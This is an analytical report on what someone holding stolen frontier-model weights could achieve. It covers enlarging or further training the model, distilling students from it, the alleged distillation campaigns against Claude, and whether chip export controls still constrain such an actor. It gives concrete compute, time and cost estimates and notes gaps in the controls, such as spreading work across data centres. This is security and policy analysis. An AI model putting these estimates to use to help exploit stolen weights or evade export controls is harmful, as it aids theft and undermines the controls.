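SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. By then the combined team had changed the base model again. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base than Grok 4.6 had and a longer RL run on tasks that take many hours. The team had enough chips and chose to do both. The score on CursorBench 4.0 rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, still behind Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Because the team changed the base and the RL together, the scores don't show how much each contributed.

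## Further pre-training and enlarging a stolen model

Cursor's team could switch to a larger base model when it wanted one, but a thief with one stolen model has to strengthen that model or pre-train another. To strengthen it, the thief resumes next-token training, either on the model as it is or after adding weights. The added weights start as copies of existing ones, so that the larger model keeps most of what the smaller one learned.

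### Ways to extend the base

The simplest option is continued pre-training, which trains the stolen model on new text without changing its size. Training the reference model on another 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 35 days. Good text is harder to get than chip time, because the model's developer has probably already used most of what is public. The thief gains most from text that is newer, more specialized or private, such as the code that Cursor used to train Kimi K2.5 further.

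The thief makes the model deeper by copying layers. Stacking places a copy of the whole sequence of layers after the original sequence. This changes the model's output, but *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (Liew and Kato, 2025) notes that stacking works well in practice once training resumes. Interposition instead places each copy directly after its original.

*Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares stacking with interposition by growing a mixture of experts from 3 to 6 billion parameters. Interposition did better once the original had trained on more than about 20 tokens per active parameter, and the reference model has trained on 187. The researchers attribute the difference to the way the average size of the weights rises gradually from layer to layer in a well-trained model. Stacking puts an early layer after the last one, which creates a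 drop about ten times the usual difference between neighbours that further training has to repair. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a more selective method, which copies only the layers that change their input least. The enlarged model scored about as well as the original before any further training.

Widening adds neurons to each layer. The thief copies a neuron and divides its outgoing weights between the copies, so a weight of 0.6 becomes two weights of 0.3. The wider model initially produces exactly the same output as the old one. In a mixture of experts, the thief can instead double the number of experts and the number each token uses. Exact copies would receive identical updates during training and stay identical, so Wang and colleagues added random noise equal to 1% of the weights' normal spread. This raised test accuracy by about 1%, but larger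 amounts of noise made the model worse. Copying layers generally gave better results than copying experts.

A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, can also be converted into a mixture of experts through a process called upcycling. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version in which the software cuts each dense block in half, copies the halves, and sets up the router to send every token to one copy of each half. The model's output is unchanged at first. Training then has to make the copies specialize, which *Marco-MoE* (2026) warns is difficult when they start out identical.

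Results from upcycling are mixed. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) reports that resetting part of the copied weights helps, and that a model with 5.9 billion active parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter dense model with about a quarter of the training compute. But an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and a colleague, 2025), found that training from scratch is more efficient above a certain number of tokens. The Allen Institute for AI doesn't use upcycling. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a published comparison, the head start from copying a dense model did not last through a longer run. Upcycling matters only to someone who has stolen a dense model, and the reference model is already a mixture of experts.

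### Liew and Kato's law

Liew and Kato measured how much a reused model gains from further training in more than 450 runs, with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each base model on web text. Then they trained it further on computer code or mathematics, or enlarged it and continued with web text. One formula fitted all the cases:

*L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E*

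L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. D₁ is the number of tokens the base model has already trained on, and D₂ is the number of new ones. The logarithm is the natural one. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their results:

- E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A sets the scale of the rest.
- α₁ sets the size of the head start. A base with more training behind it begins with a lower loss.
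- α₂ sets how fast the loss falls as new tokens are added.
- α₃ reduces that speed as D₁ grows, so a more heavily trained base gains less from each further token.

The last constant is the paper's main finding. When Liew and Kato removed it, the formula's error for models doubled by stacking rose more than two and a half times.

The table shows the size of the effect, calculated with their published constants. Each percentage is how much the data-dependent part of the loss (the first term of the formula) falls when the number of new tokens increases tenfold.

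| Tokens already used | Doubled by stacking | Continued pre-training on code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9.4% | 20.7% |
| 1 trillion | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| 10 trillion | 6.5% | 19.8% |
| 56 trillion (reference model) | 5.4% | 19.5% |

Past training hardly reduces the gain from continued pre-training on code, but it nearly halves the gain from stacking. However, the column for code overstates what a thief would gain, because code and mathematics made up only about 0.3% of the base models' training text, while a frontier model has already trained on a great deal of both. If the new text is similar to the old, Liew and Kato expect the loss to depend simply on the total number of tokens. By that rule, going from 56 to 66 trillion tokens would lower the data-dependent part of the reference model's loss by only 1.5%.

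A heavily trained base can still be a good choice, even though it gains less per token. Liew and Kato doubled the size of a half-billion-parameter model and trained it on 258 billion more tokens. The version whose base had seen 74 billion tokens finished with a loss of 2.162, slightly better than the 2.166 of the version whose base had seen 9 billion. This gap was half what it had been at 148 billion tokens, and the formula predicts that the less trained base would eventually overtake the other. The researchers looked for this with a much smaller model and found only random variation.

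### The law applied to the reference model

Suppose the thief doubles the reference model by stacking and trains it on 10 trillion tokens. To compare models of different sizes, Liew and Kato add a term for the number of parameters before doubling. With 56 trillion tokens already used, the exponent on the new tokens is −0.119 + 0.003 × 31.66, or −0.024, and the predicted loss is:

*L = 33.394 × (5.6 × 10¹³)^(−0.087) × (10¹³)^(−0.024) + 22.471 × (3 × 10¹¹)^(−0.173) + 0.041 ≈ 1.31*

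Liew and Kato's constants for training from scratch predict a loss of 1.29 for a new model of the doubled size after the same 10 trillion tokens, so under their law the thief should start again. They calculate that for a 100-billion-parameter base, training from scratch is better beyond about 13 trillion tokens, if the base has seen as many tokens as the thief plans to add. Their approximation puts this threshold at about 6.4 trillion tokens for a 300-billion-parameter model.

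But a new model that beats the enlarged one could still be worse than the stolen one. The same constants give the stolen model a loss of 1.23. A new model with 600 billion active parameters would need about 25 trillion tokens to match that, which would take nearly six months on the thief's cluster.

The prediction for the enlarged model is also hard to believe. A loss of 1.31 would mean that the model was worse after 10 trillion tokens of further training than when the thief stole it. Liew and Kato fitted separate constants for base models and enlarged ones, so the formulas can contradict each other this far outside the experiments. The reference model has about 300 times as many active parameters as their largest model, and was trained on about 750 times as many tokens as their most heavily trained base.

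The published constants are too imprecise to compare these options, even within the range of the experiments. For the doubled half-billion-parameter model above, they give a loss of 1.93, while the researchers measured 2.16. This error is much larger than the differences between the options. Raising α₃ from 0.003 to about 0.0033 would correct it, but would also greatly lower the 13-trillion threshold. The experiments support the general finding that enlarging a heavily trained model brings diminishing gains, but they can't establish when a thief with a frontier model should start again.

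### Evidence from larger models

Wang and colleagues ran the best test at a larger scale. They saved copies of their 3-billion-parameter model at various stages of its training, doubled the size of each copy, and gave each one the same 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of further training. Copies that had more training before they were enlarged generally performed better at the end, which at first seems to contradict Liew and Kato's result. The table shows each enlarged model's average accuracy on a set of standard tests.

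| Training steps before doubling | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (new model) | 30.6% | 38.8% | 8.2 points |
| 8,000 | 35.7% | 42.1% | 6.4 points |
| 48,000 | 42.3% | 47.2% | 4.9 points |
| 88,000 | 46.4% | 49.0% | 2.6 points |
| 96,000 (finished model) | 46.2% | 48.5% | 2.3 points |

The last column agrees with Liew and Kato, since the gain shrinks as the earlier training grows. The two papers emphasize different sides of this pattern, and Wang and colleagues' side matters more to a thief, who didn't have to do the earlier training and cares mainly about the final result.

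Their largest experiment began with a model of 17 billion parameters, 2.1 billion of them active, trained on 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more tokens, then doubled its experts and trained it on another 100 billion. The final model had 70 billion parameters and scored 64.2%, which was 5.6 points above the original and 6.2 points above a model trained from scratch with as much compute as the additional training used. When the 17-billion-parameter model was instead trained further to the same total compute, it scored only 3 points below the 70-billion-parameter one, so roughly half of the improvement over the original came from more training.

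This is encouraging for a thief in one respect, because the 17-billion-parameter model was trained on 286 tokens per active parameter, more than the reference model's 187. If how much a model can still gain depends on the number of tokens relative to its size, the reference model is within the range that Wang and colleagues tested, but if it depends on the absolute number of tokens, as in Liew and Kato's formula, the reference model is far outside that range.

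Doubling the layers roughly doubles the compute per token, so although the first 300 billion tokens after the enlargement raised the score by 3.4 points, they took about as much compute as all the training before it. Adding the same proportion of compute to the reference model would take about 28 trillion tokens and 195 days, as long as repeating its original pre-training. Wang and colleagues advise adding at least the same order of magnitude of compute as the base model took if the enlarged model is to match one trained from scratch with the same total compute. The thief's 10 trillion tokens would take 36% as much compute as the original pre-training.

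Some developers have used growth for larger models, but they started from lightly trained ones. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan trained a 14-layer version of its model LongCat-Flash on only tens of billions of tokens before stacking its layers to make a 28-layer model. Meituan also kept the state of the training run, including the learning-rate schedule. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports growing a small dense model in stages into a mixture of experts with 120 billion parameters, on a single machine with eight chips. This result shows that growing a model can require little hardware, but not how much a finished frontier model would gain from it.

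### Restarting a finished model

A developer who plans to enlarge a model can do so at a convenient point in its training. A thief has only the finished model and has to raise the learning rate (the size of the training steps) from its low final value. The loss then rises for a while before it starts to fall. When Liew and Kato kept the rate low instead, the final models were worse.

This handicap appears small in Wang and colleagues' table, where the finished model scored half a point below the one saved 8,000 steps earlier. But both were saved while the learning rate was already falling, and the researchers recommend using a version from before that period. They also think a better learning rate might recover some of the lost performance.

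A more worrying possibility is that a model gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested for loss of plasticity by training models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. At intervals they copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight.

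At first, most of the models became better at learning Vietnamese as their training continued. Eventually all of them became worse at it, the smaller ones sooner. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

*Tokens before the decline ≈ 5 billion × 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269*

P is the number of parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and about 9 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model. This roughly agrees with earlier work by Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pre-training, but saw no consistent effect in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion.

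For 300 billion parameters, the formula gives about 200 trillion tokens, well beyond the reference model's 56 trillion. This would favor the thief, but the estimate extrapolates to a model nearly a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested. It also suggests that Liew and Kato's formula may overstate the slowdown for large models, because that formula accounts for the number of tokens but not the size of the model.

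Neither group found a clear cause for the decline in learning. Liew and Kato saw that heavily trained models produce larger gradients when training resumes, which may make the weights harder to adjust. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that parts of some models had nearly stopped contributing, including over 95% of the neurons in one layer, but this inactivity did not reliably match the decline. Resetting inactive neurons might help, and a thief could try it without the developer's records.

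Forgetting is the more familiar problem, and Gnani's model lost some of its English this way. Developers normally limit forgetting by replay, mixing some of the original training data with the new. Liew and Kato used 25% old data in one set of runs, but they measured only how well the models learned the new material, not how much of the old the models kept.

Without the original data, the thief would have to use public text that probably resembles it or generate replacements with the stolen model. Generating 2.5 trillion tokens, a quarter of 10 trillion, with the reference model would occupy the whole cluster for nearly four weeks at the 3.3% utilization estimated earlier for rollouts. Producing shorter texts in larger batches would take less time.

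The studies of growth and plasticity cited here all used models that had not been post-trained. Months of further training on ordinary text could weaken what a stolen model learned in post-training, so the thief would probably have to repeat at least part of that post-training.

### What doubling the reference model would cost

Copying every layer of the reference model would double its active parameters from 300 billion to 600 billion. If the original has 2 trillion weights in total, the enlarged model would have about 4 trillion, and a single copy in 16-bit form would need at least 100 H100s instead of 50. The table compares this plan with the alternatives. The last row assumes that the thief repeats RL on 4.2 trillion tokens, the number that 10²⁵ FLOP would cover on the original model.

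| Training | Compute | Utilization | Time on the thief's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size, 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 35 days |
| Doubled, 10 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 70 days |
| Doubled, 28 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 30% | 195 days |
| RL on the doubled model | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10% | 117 days |

The 70-day run on 20,000 H100s would use about 34 million chip-hours and cost $50 million to $100 million at the rental prices used earlier. If the thief also has to repeat the RL, the whole project would take 187 days, most of it spent on RL. That is nearly as long as the original pre-training.

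The thief might avoid much of that RL by fine-tuning the doubled model on example answers written by the original stolen model. Fine-tuning on 16 billion tokens, as many as Phi-4-reasoning used, would take under three hours, not counting the time to generate the answers. This would probably restore the model's way of answering and some of its reasoning. The doubled model would surpass the original only if it benefited from its extra size, and no published experiment shows how much a frontier model would gain. Every use of the doubled model would also take twice as much compute, including each rollout in any later RL.

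## Training a new model with the stolen one as teacher

The thief can train a separate model, called the student, with the stolen model as its teacher, instead of enlarging the stolen model. The stolen model can write the student's training text, including answers with their full reasoning. It can also supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. It can grade the student's attempts in reinforcement learning (RL) and do some of the project's research and engineering.

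Distillation means training a model on the text or probabilities that another model produces. Developers routinely distil their own models. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. A thief has less to gain from distillation than someone without the weights, because the thief can already use all of the stolen model's abilities by running it. A student model that merely matches the teacher is useful only if it costs less to run, and a next-generation model has to surpass the teacher.

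### Learning from probabilities

Ordinary pre-training corrects a model towards the one token that actually came next. If a text says that a doctor prescribed aspirin, "aspirin" counts as entirely right and every other word as entirely wrong. A teacher might instead give aspirin 40%, ibuprofen 25% and paracetamol 20%, so a single example also shows the student which other words would have fitted. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students to minimize this quantity at each token:

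*Loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of the student's probability)*

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

The student can learn this way from any text, but the text is always someone else's. In use, the student has to continue its own text, mistakes included, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch. The student attempts a task, the teacher calculates its own probabilities at each token of the attempt, and the algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's part takes 8 FLOP per parameter, as in RL, and the teacher's reading adds 2:

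*Compute ≈ (8 × student's active parameters + 2 × teacher's active parameters) × tokens*

Training a student with 30 billion active parameters takes 840 billion FLOP per token when the reference model is the teacher, and running the teacher accounts for 71% of that.

The stolen model could instead read the whole attempt and give it a single grade, for about the same compute. On-policy distillation gives a correction at every token, which makes up for the lack of information that Ord sees in RL. However, the correction measures agreement with the teacher rather than success. Distillation therefore discourages valid solutions that differ from the teacher's usual approach, according to *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026). The paper's method gives more weight to the teacher's choices that raise the student's chance of success.

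### What the weights add to paid access

Anyone with an account can buy a model's text or use the model as a judge. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) contrasts these ordinary outputs with full hidden reasoning, records of an agent's work and token probabilities. Someone with the weights can get all of these by running the model. The developer can't cut off the thief's access, and only the thief's chips limit how much text the model can generate. At 10% utilization, the reference cluster could generate about 285 billion tokens a day.

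Paid access has some advantages over theft. The developer's chips generate the outputs, and the customer can switch to a better teacher whenever the developer releases one, while a stolen teacher stays as good as it was when it was taken. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company MiniMax was secretly collecting outputs from Claude when a new Claude model came out, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

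### Costs in the reference case

Writing 10 trillion tokens with the stolen model takes 2 × 300 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table assumes 10% utilization, higher than the 3.3% estimated for RL rollouts, because the thief can choose shorter texts and generate them in large batches. At 3.3%, the job would take 106 days instead of 35.

| Task | Compute | Utilization | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
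| Write 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10% | 35 days |
| Calculate probabilities on 10 trillion existing tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% | 12 days |
| Train a student with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% | 3.5 days |
| Write 56 trillion tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10% | 195 days |
| Calculate probabilities on 56 trillion existing tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | 65 days |
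| Train a student as large as the teacher on 56 trillion tokens | 10²⁶ FLOP | 30% | 195 days |

For the small student, generating text with the teacher takes ten times as long as the training. At the rental prices used earlier, generating the text would cost $25 million to $50 million, compared with $2.5 million to $5 million for the training. The thief could save most of the generation time by collecting existing text and using the stolen model only to calculate the probabilities, because the model can then process a whole passage at once instead of one token after another.

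Storing all of the teacher's probabilities for 10 trillion tokens would take 2 exabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per probability. Keeping only the 50 most likely tokens at each position would reduce that to about 3 petabytes. The thief could also avoid storing the probabilities by running the teacher alongside the student.

A student as large as the teacher needs the full 10²⁶ FLOP again, however good its teacher is. If the stolen model also writes all the text, the project takes more than a year. Training the student on the stolen model's probabilities for existing text takes 260 days, which is still longer than ordinary pre-training because each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. Distillation between models of equal size therefore saves compute only if the student can learn as much from more than a quarter fewer tokens. For a student with twice the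 teacher's active parameters, the break-even point is about a seventh fewer, but training such a student on 56 trillion tokens would take about 390 days even without distillation.

### Whether students surpass their teachers

The best-known early example is DeepSeek-R1. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits DeepSeek with first showing, in 2025, that a strong teacher could give small models substantial reasoning ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on worked answers written by R1. This was good evidence that distillation can transfer a skill to a smaller model with little compute. Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was later distilled from R1, surpassed it with further RL.

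*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states flatly that a teacher puts a ceiling on the student's performance, citing a study from 2024. Busbridge and colleagues' results are less simple. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. Their law has this general form:

*Student's loss = teacher's loss + error in imitating the teacher*

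The error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. But past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to imitate. The researchers call this the capacity gap and find that it depends on how well each model learns, not only on size.

Some students did better than their teachers, even though the formula never puts the student's loss below the teacher's. The researchers also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough compute or data. Distillation can save compute when the teacher already exists and the student's budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. A thief with few chips and a large student might meet both conditions. But nobody has tested the threshold at this scale, since the reference model has 24 times as many active parameters as the largest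 model in the study. The researchers also judged models by how well they predicted web text, which is weak evidence of how well they would handle long reasoning.

Several studies of reasoning find that the strongest teacher is often the wrong choice. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher could be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) similarly found that, in on-policy distillation, a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained with RL gave much worse guidance than its 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart. The paper concludes that a teacher helps when it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens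 in a student's correct attempts than to those in incorrect ones.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a teacher that produced a better student than a higher-scoring teacher did because it reasoned more like the student. The teacher also needs to have learned something the student has not. For example, in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), teachers with additional RL improved students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters even when training used only problems that the teachers could not solve. Teachers that had followed the same training recipe as the students did not help, even on problems the teachers solved every time.

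A teacher's wrong answers therefore need not limit the student, at least in small models. But the second result is discouraging for a thief who wants to train the stolen model further on its own outputs, because the teacher and student would then have had the same training.

Two recent methods try to make the student better than its teacher. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), the training signal depends on how the teacher's probabilities differ from those of a reference model. Multiplying the signal by more than 1 pushes the student further in the direction the teacher moved from the reference. This consistently improved on ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and programming. With a large teacher and a small student, it worked best when the reference was the teacher before RL. The thief would not have that checkpoint, which stays on the developer's machines. But if the thief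 trains the stolen model further with RL, the stolen model as it was before that training can be the reference.

Most on-policy methods need a teacher at least as capable as the student, which is a problem at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses small models that take little compute to train to build a substitute teacher for a larger student. A thief might train small specialists with RL and transfer what they learned to the stolen model. This would reduce the compute needed for RL, but the thief would still need tasks and reliable scoring.

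Checking answers automatically is a more direct way to outperform the teacher. Suppose the stolen model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts. It needs ten attempts on average to produce one correct answer, or 500,000 tokens at 50,000 per attempt. A million such answers would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about five days on the cluster at 3.3% utilization. Fine-tuning the stolen model on only the correct attempts would take just over four hours. The fine-tuned model should be more reliable than the teacher on similar problems. But this is in effect a simple form of RL, and the model can't learn anything from a problem it never solves.

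Without checks, repeatedly training a model on its own text tends to make it worse. If each of a million documents has a one-in-a-million chance of including some obscure fact, there is a 37% chance that none of them will. A student trained only on those documents would then be unable to learn the fact or pass it on. Over several generations, rare knowledge disappears and errors accumulate, which researchers call model collapse. The thief can limit this by mixing in human-written text and discarding answers that fail a test, so that each generation learns from something besides the one before it.

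### The alleged distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says the companies wanted answers to train on and tasks for RL, and that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers as a reward model. A thief could use stolen weights in the same three ways.

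Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It alleges that Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July and used Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. It also attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same period and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had told American lawmakers in June about 28.8 million exchanges by operators linked to Alibaba between late April and early June.

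The evidence comes largely from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. The FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made similar accusations in a joint warning, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The three companies accused in February had not replied when TechInformed published its account, and Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese Embassy called a similar claim by the White House "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and says the accusations are meant to hold back China's progress.

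Even if the counts are right, they do not show how much the companies' models improved. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain would be hard for outsiders to measure. Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in the February report, yet makes some of China's most capable models. He also quotes Elon Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

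Sokhansanj wrote in July, before Anthropic published its newer figures. DeepSeek's alleged two-week total is now about 80 times its earlier one, which weakens his comparison. He also saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining hidden reasoning, but Anthropic now alleges that several companies were. His main question, how much distillation contributes, is still open, although Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

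A thief could generate the same amount of material in hours or days. If each exchange contains 10,000 tokens of output, the 16 million exchanges in the February report come to 160 billion tokens, which the reference cluster could generate in less than 14 hours. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would take about five days. These estimates leave out the processing of input text, which can be long in programming tasks, but generating this much data would still be a small job for the cluster.

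The campaigns are better evidence that distillation can help a company catch up than that it can put one ahead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. Distillation may have helped keep the gap that small, but someone with stolen frontier weights has already closed the gap and needs a way to move ahead.

### Research by the stolen model

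Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude for help developing RL environments and researching model architecture. If a stolen model did such work well enough, the thief could use it to find better training methods and train a successor with them. Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times faster and thinks stealing it could let a lagging country overtake the leader.

Current models can probably do parts of this work. Reflection AI and Cursor say that agents already build RL tasks for them. But no model in Hong's test met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Building a task to a fixed recipe is also much easier than deciding which research idea is worth a month of computing.

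Even excellent AI researchers would have to wait for experiments. If h is the share of a project's time spent waiting for chips, and the model does everything else s times faster, then:

*Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)*

If a project spends half its time waiting on compute, doing the other work five times faster makes the whole project only 1.7 times faster. Even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed. If waiting takes 20% of the time, the same fivefold improvement makes the project 2.8 times faster. A thief with fewer chips than the developer would spend more time waiting, so a stolen model would probably speed up the thief's research less than it did the developer's.

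The formula assumes that the researchers run the same experiments as before. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, or get reliable answers from smaller ones. But small tests can be misleading, as Khatri and colleagues found with RL methods, and checking the results in longer runs takes compute that a thief lacks.

Efficiency work is more promising because engineers can often test a change in minutes. For example, raising RL utilization from 10% to 20% would shorten the 58-day run to 29 days without any new theory of learning. A stolen model that could write better code for the chips, or reduce the time they sit idle, would let the thief do more computation on the same cluster, up to the chips' peak speed.

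The AI researchers would also need chips to run. A thousand copies of the reference model, each writing 50 tokens a second at 3.3% utilization, would occupy about 920 of the thief's 20,000 chips. Ten thousand copies would occupy nearly half the cluster, leaving fewer chips for testing their ideas. A distilled student with 30 billion active parameters would use a tenth of the compute per token, so the thief could give it the routine work and save the stolen model for harder decisions. The developer can do the same with the original model and will probably have more chips for experiments.

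## What chip export controls still deny after a theft

Export controls partly determine how many chips a thief can use. American controls mainly target China, whose developers together have far more than the 20,000 chips in the reference case but far fewer than their American competitors. A theft would spare a Chinese developer the work of catching up with a particular model, but would not supply any chips for building the next one.

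### The rules in late 2026

Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's two newest families of AI chips, Blackwell and Rubin. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for an older chip, the H200, case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, checks on buyers, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips of this class, or as much compute as a typical American frontier company owned, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*.

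Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. The Chinese government also restricts imports of the H200 because it wants companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Together, the waiting chips have 30 times the peak speed of the reference cluster, so a Chinese decision to admit them could matter more to a thief than many changes to US export controls.

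A second rule took effect on 19 November and covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, a practice that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) described in April as generally legal. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies from China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other places. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the existing controls. It also claims that some of the earlier arrangements were already illegal, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

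The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates and, with an exception for certain American companies, to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

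With 750 H100s, a thief could fine-tune the reference model on 16 billion tokens in about 36 hours, but adding 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning (RL) would take more than four years. The threshold therefore separates small-scale fine-tuning from large-scale training fairly well, at least for a thief who relies on one data centre.

The threshold works less well when the thief can spread the work across sites. Sites that operate as a single pool count together, and an exporter must ask who a data centre's customers are. But generating text for reinforcement learning needs little communication between sites, and the operator of one site may not know what its customer is doing at the others. Total processing performance (TPP) also leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits generation, because it measures only arithmetic. About 5,000 chips with the H20's arithmetic speed would reach the threshold,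 and for many tasks they would generate far more text than 750 H100s, which have about the same total TPP.

The same rule formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced, and with it an export-control category for AI model weights. Congress may soon add to the chip rules. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which still had to pass. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to advanced chips. Another would require a way to track the location of exported chips, and the third would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment.

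### How much compute each side has

The table gives the best public estimates in H100-equivalents, a unit that weights chips by their peak speed. The figures for American laboratories are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The figure for China is for roughly the same date and comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| User | Median estimate | 90% range |
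|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All of China, including chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| The reference thief | 0.02 million | |

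The five American laboratories together had more than twice as much compute as all of China, and OpenAI alone had over 60% as much as China. China's total is also divided among many companies, most of which need chips to serve their own customers.

ChinaTalk built its total from 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and about a million rented abroad. A second estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, gave nearly the same total. The rented share is the least certain, and the November rule targets it. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This seems too pessimistic, since a run entirely inside a Malaysian data centre doesn't need a fast connection to China.

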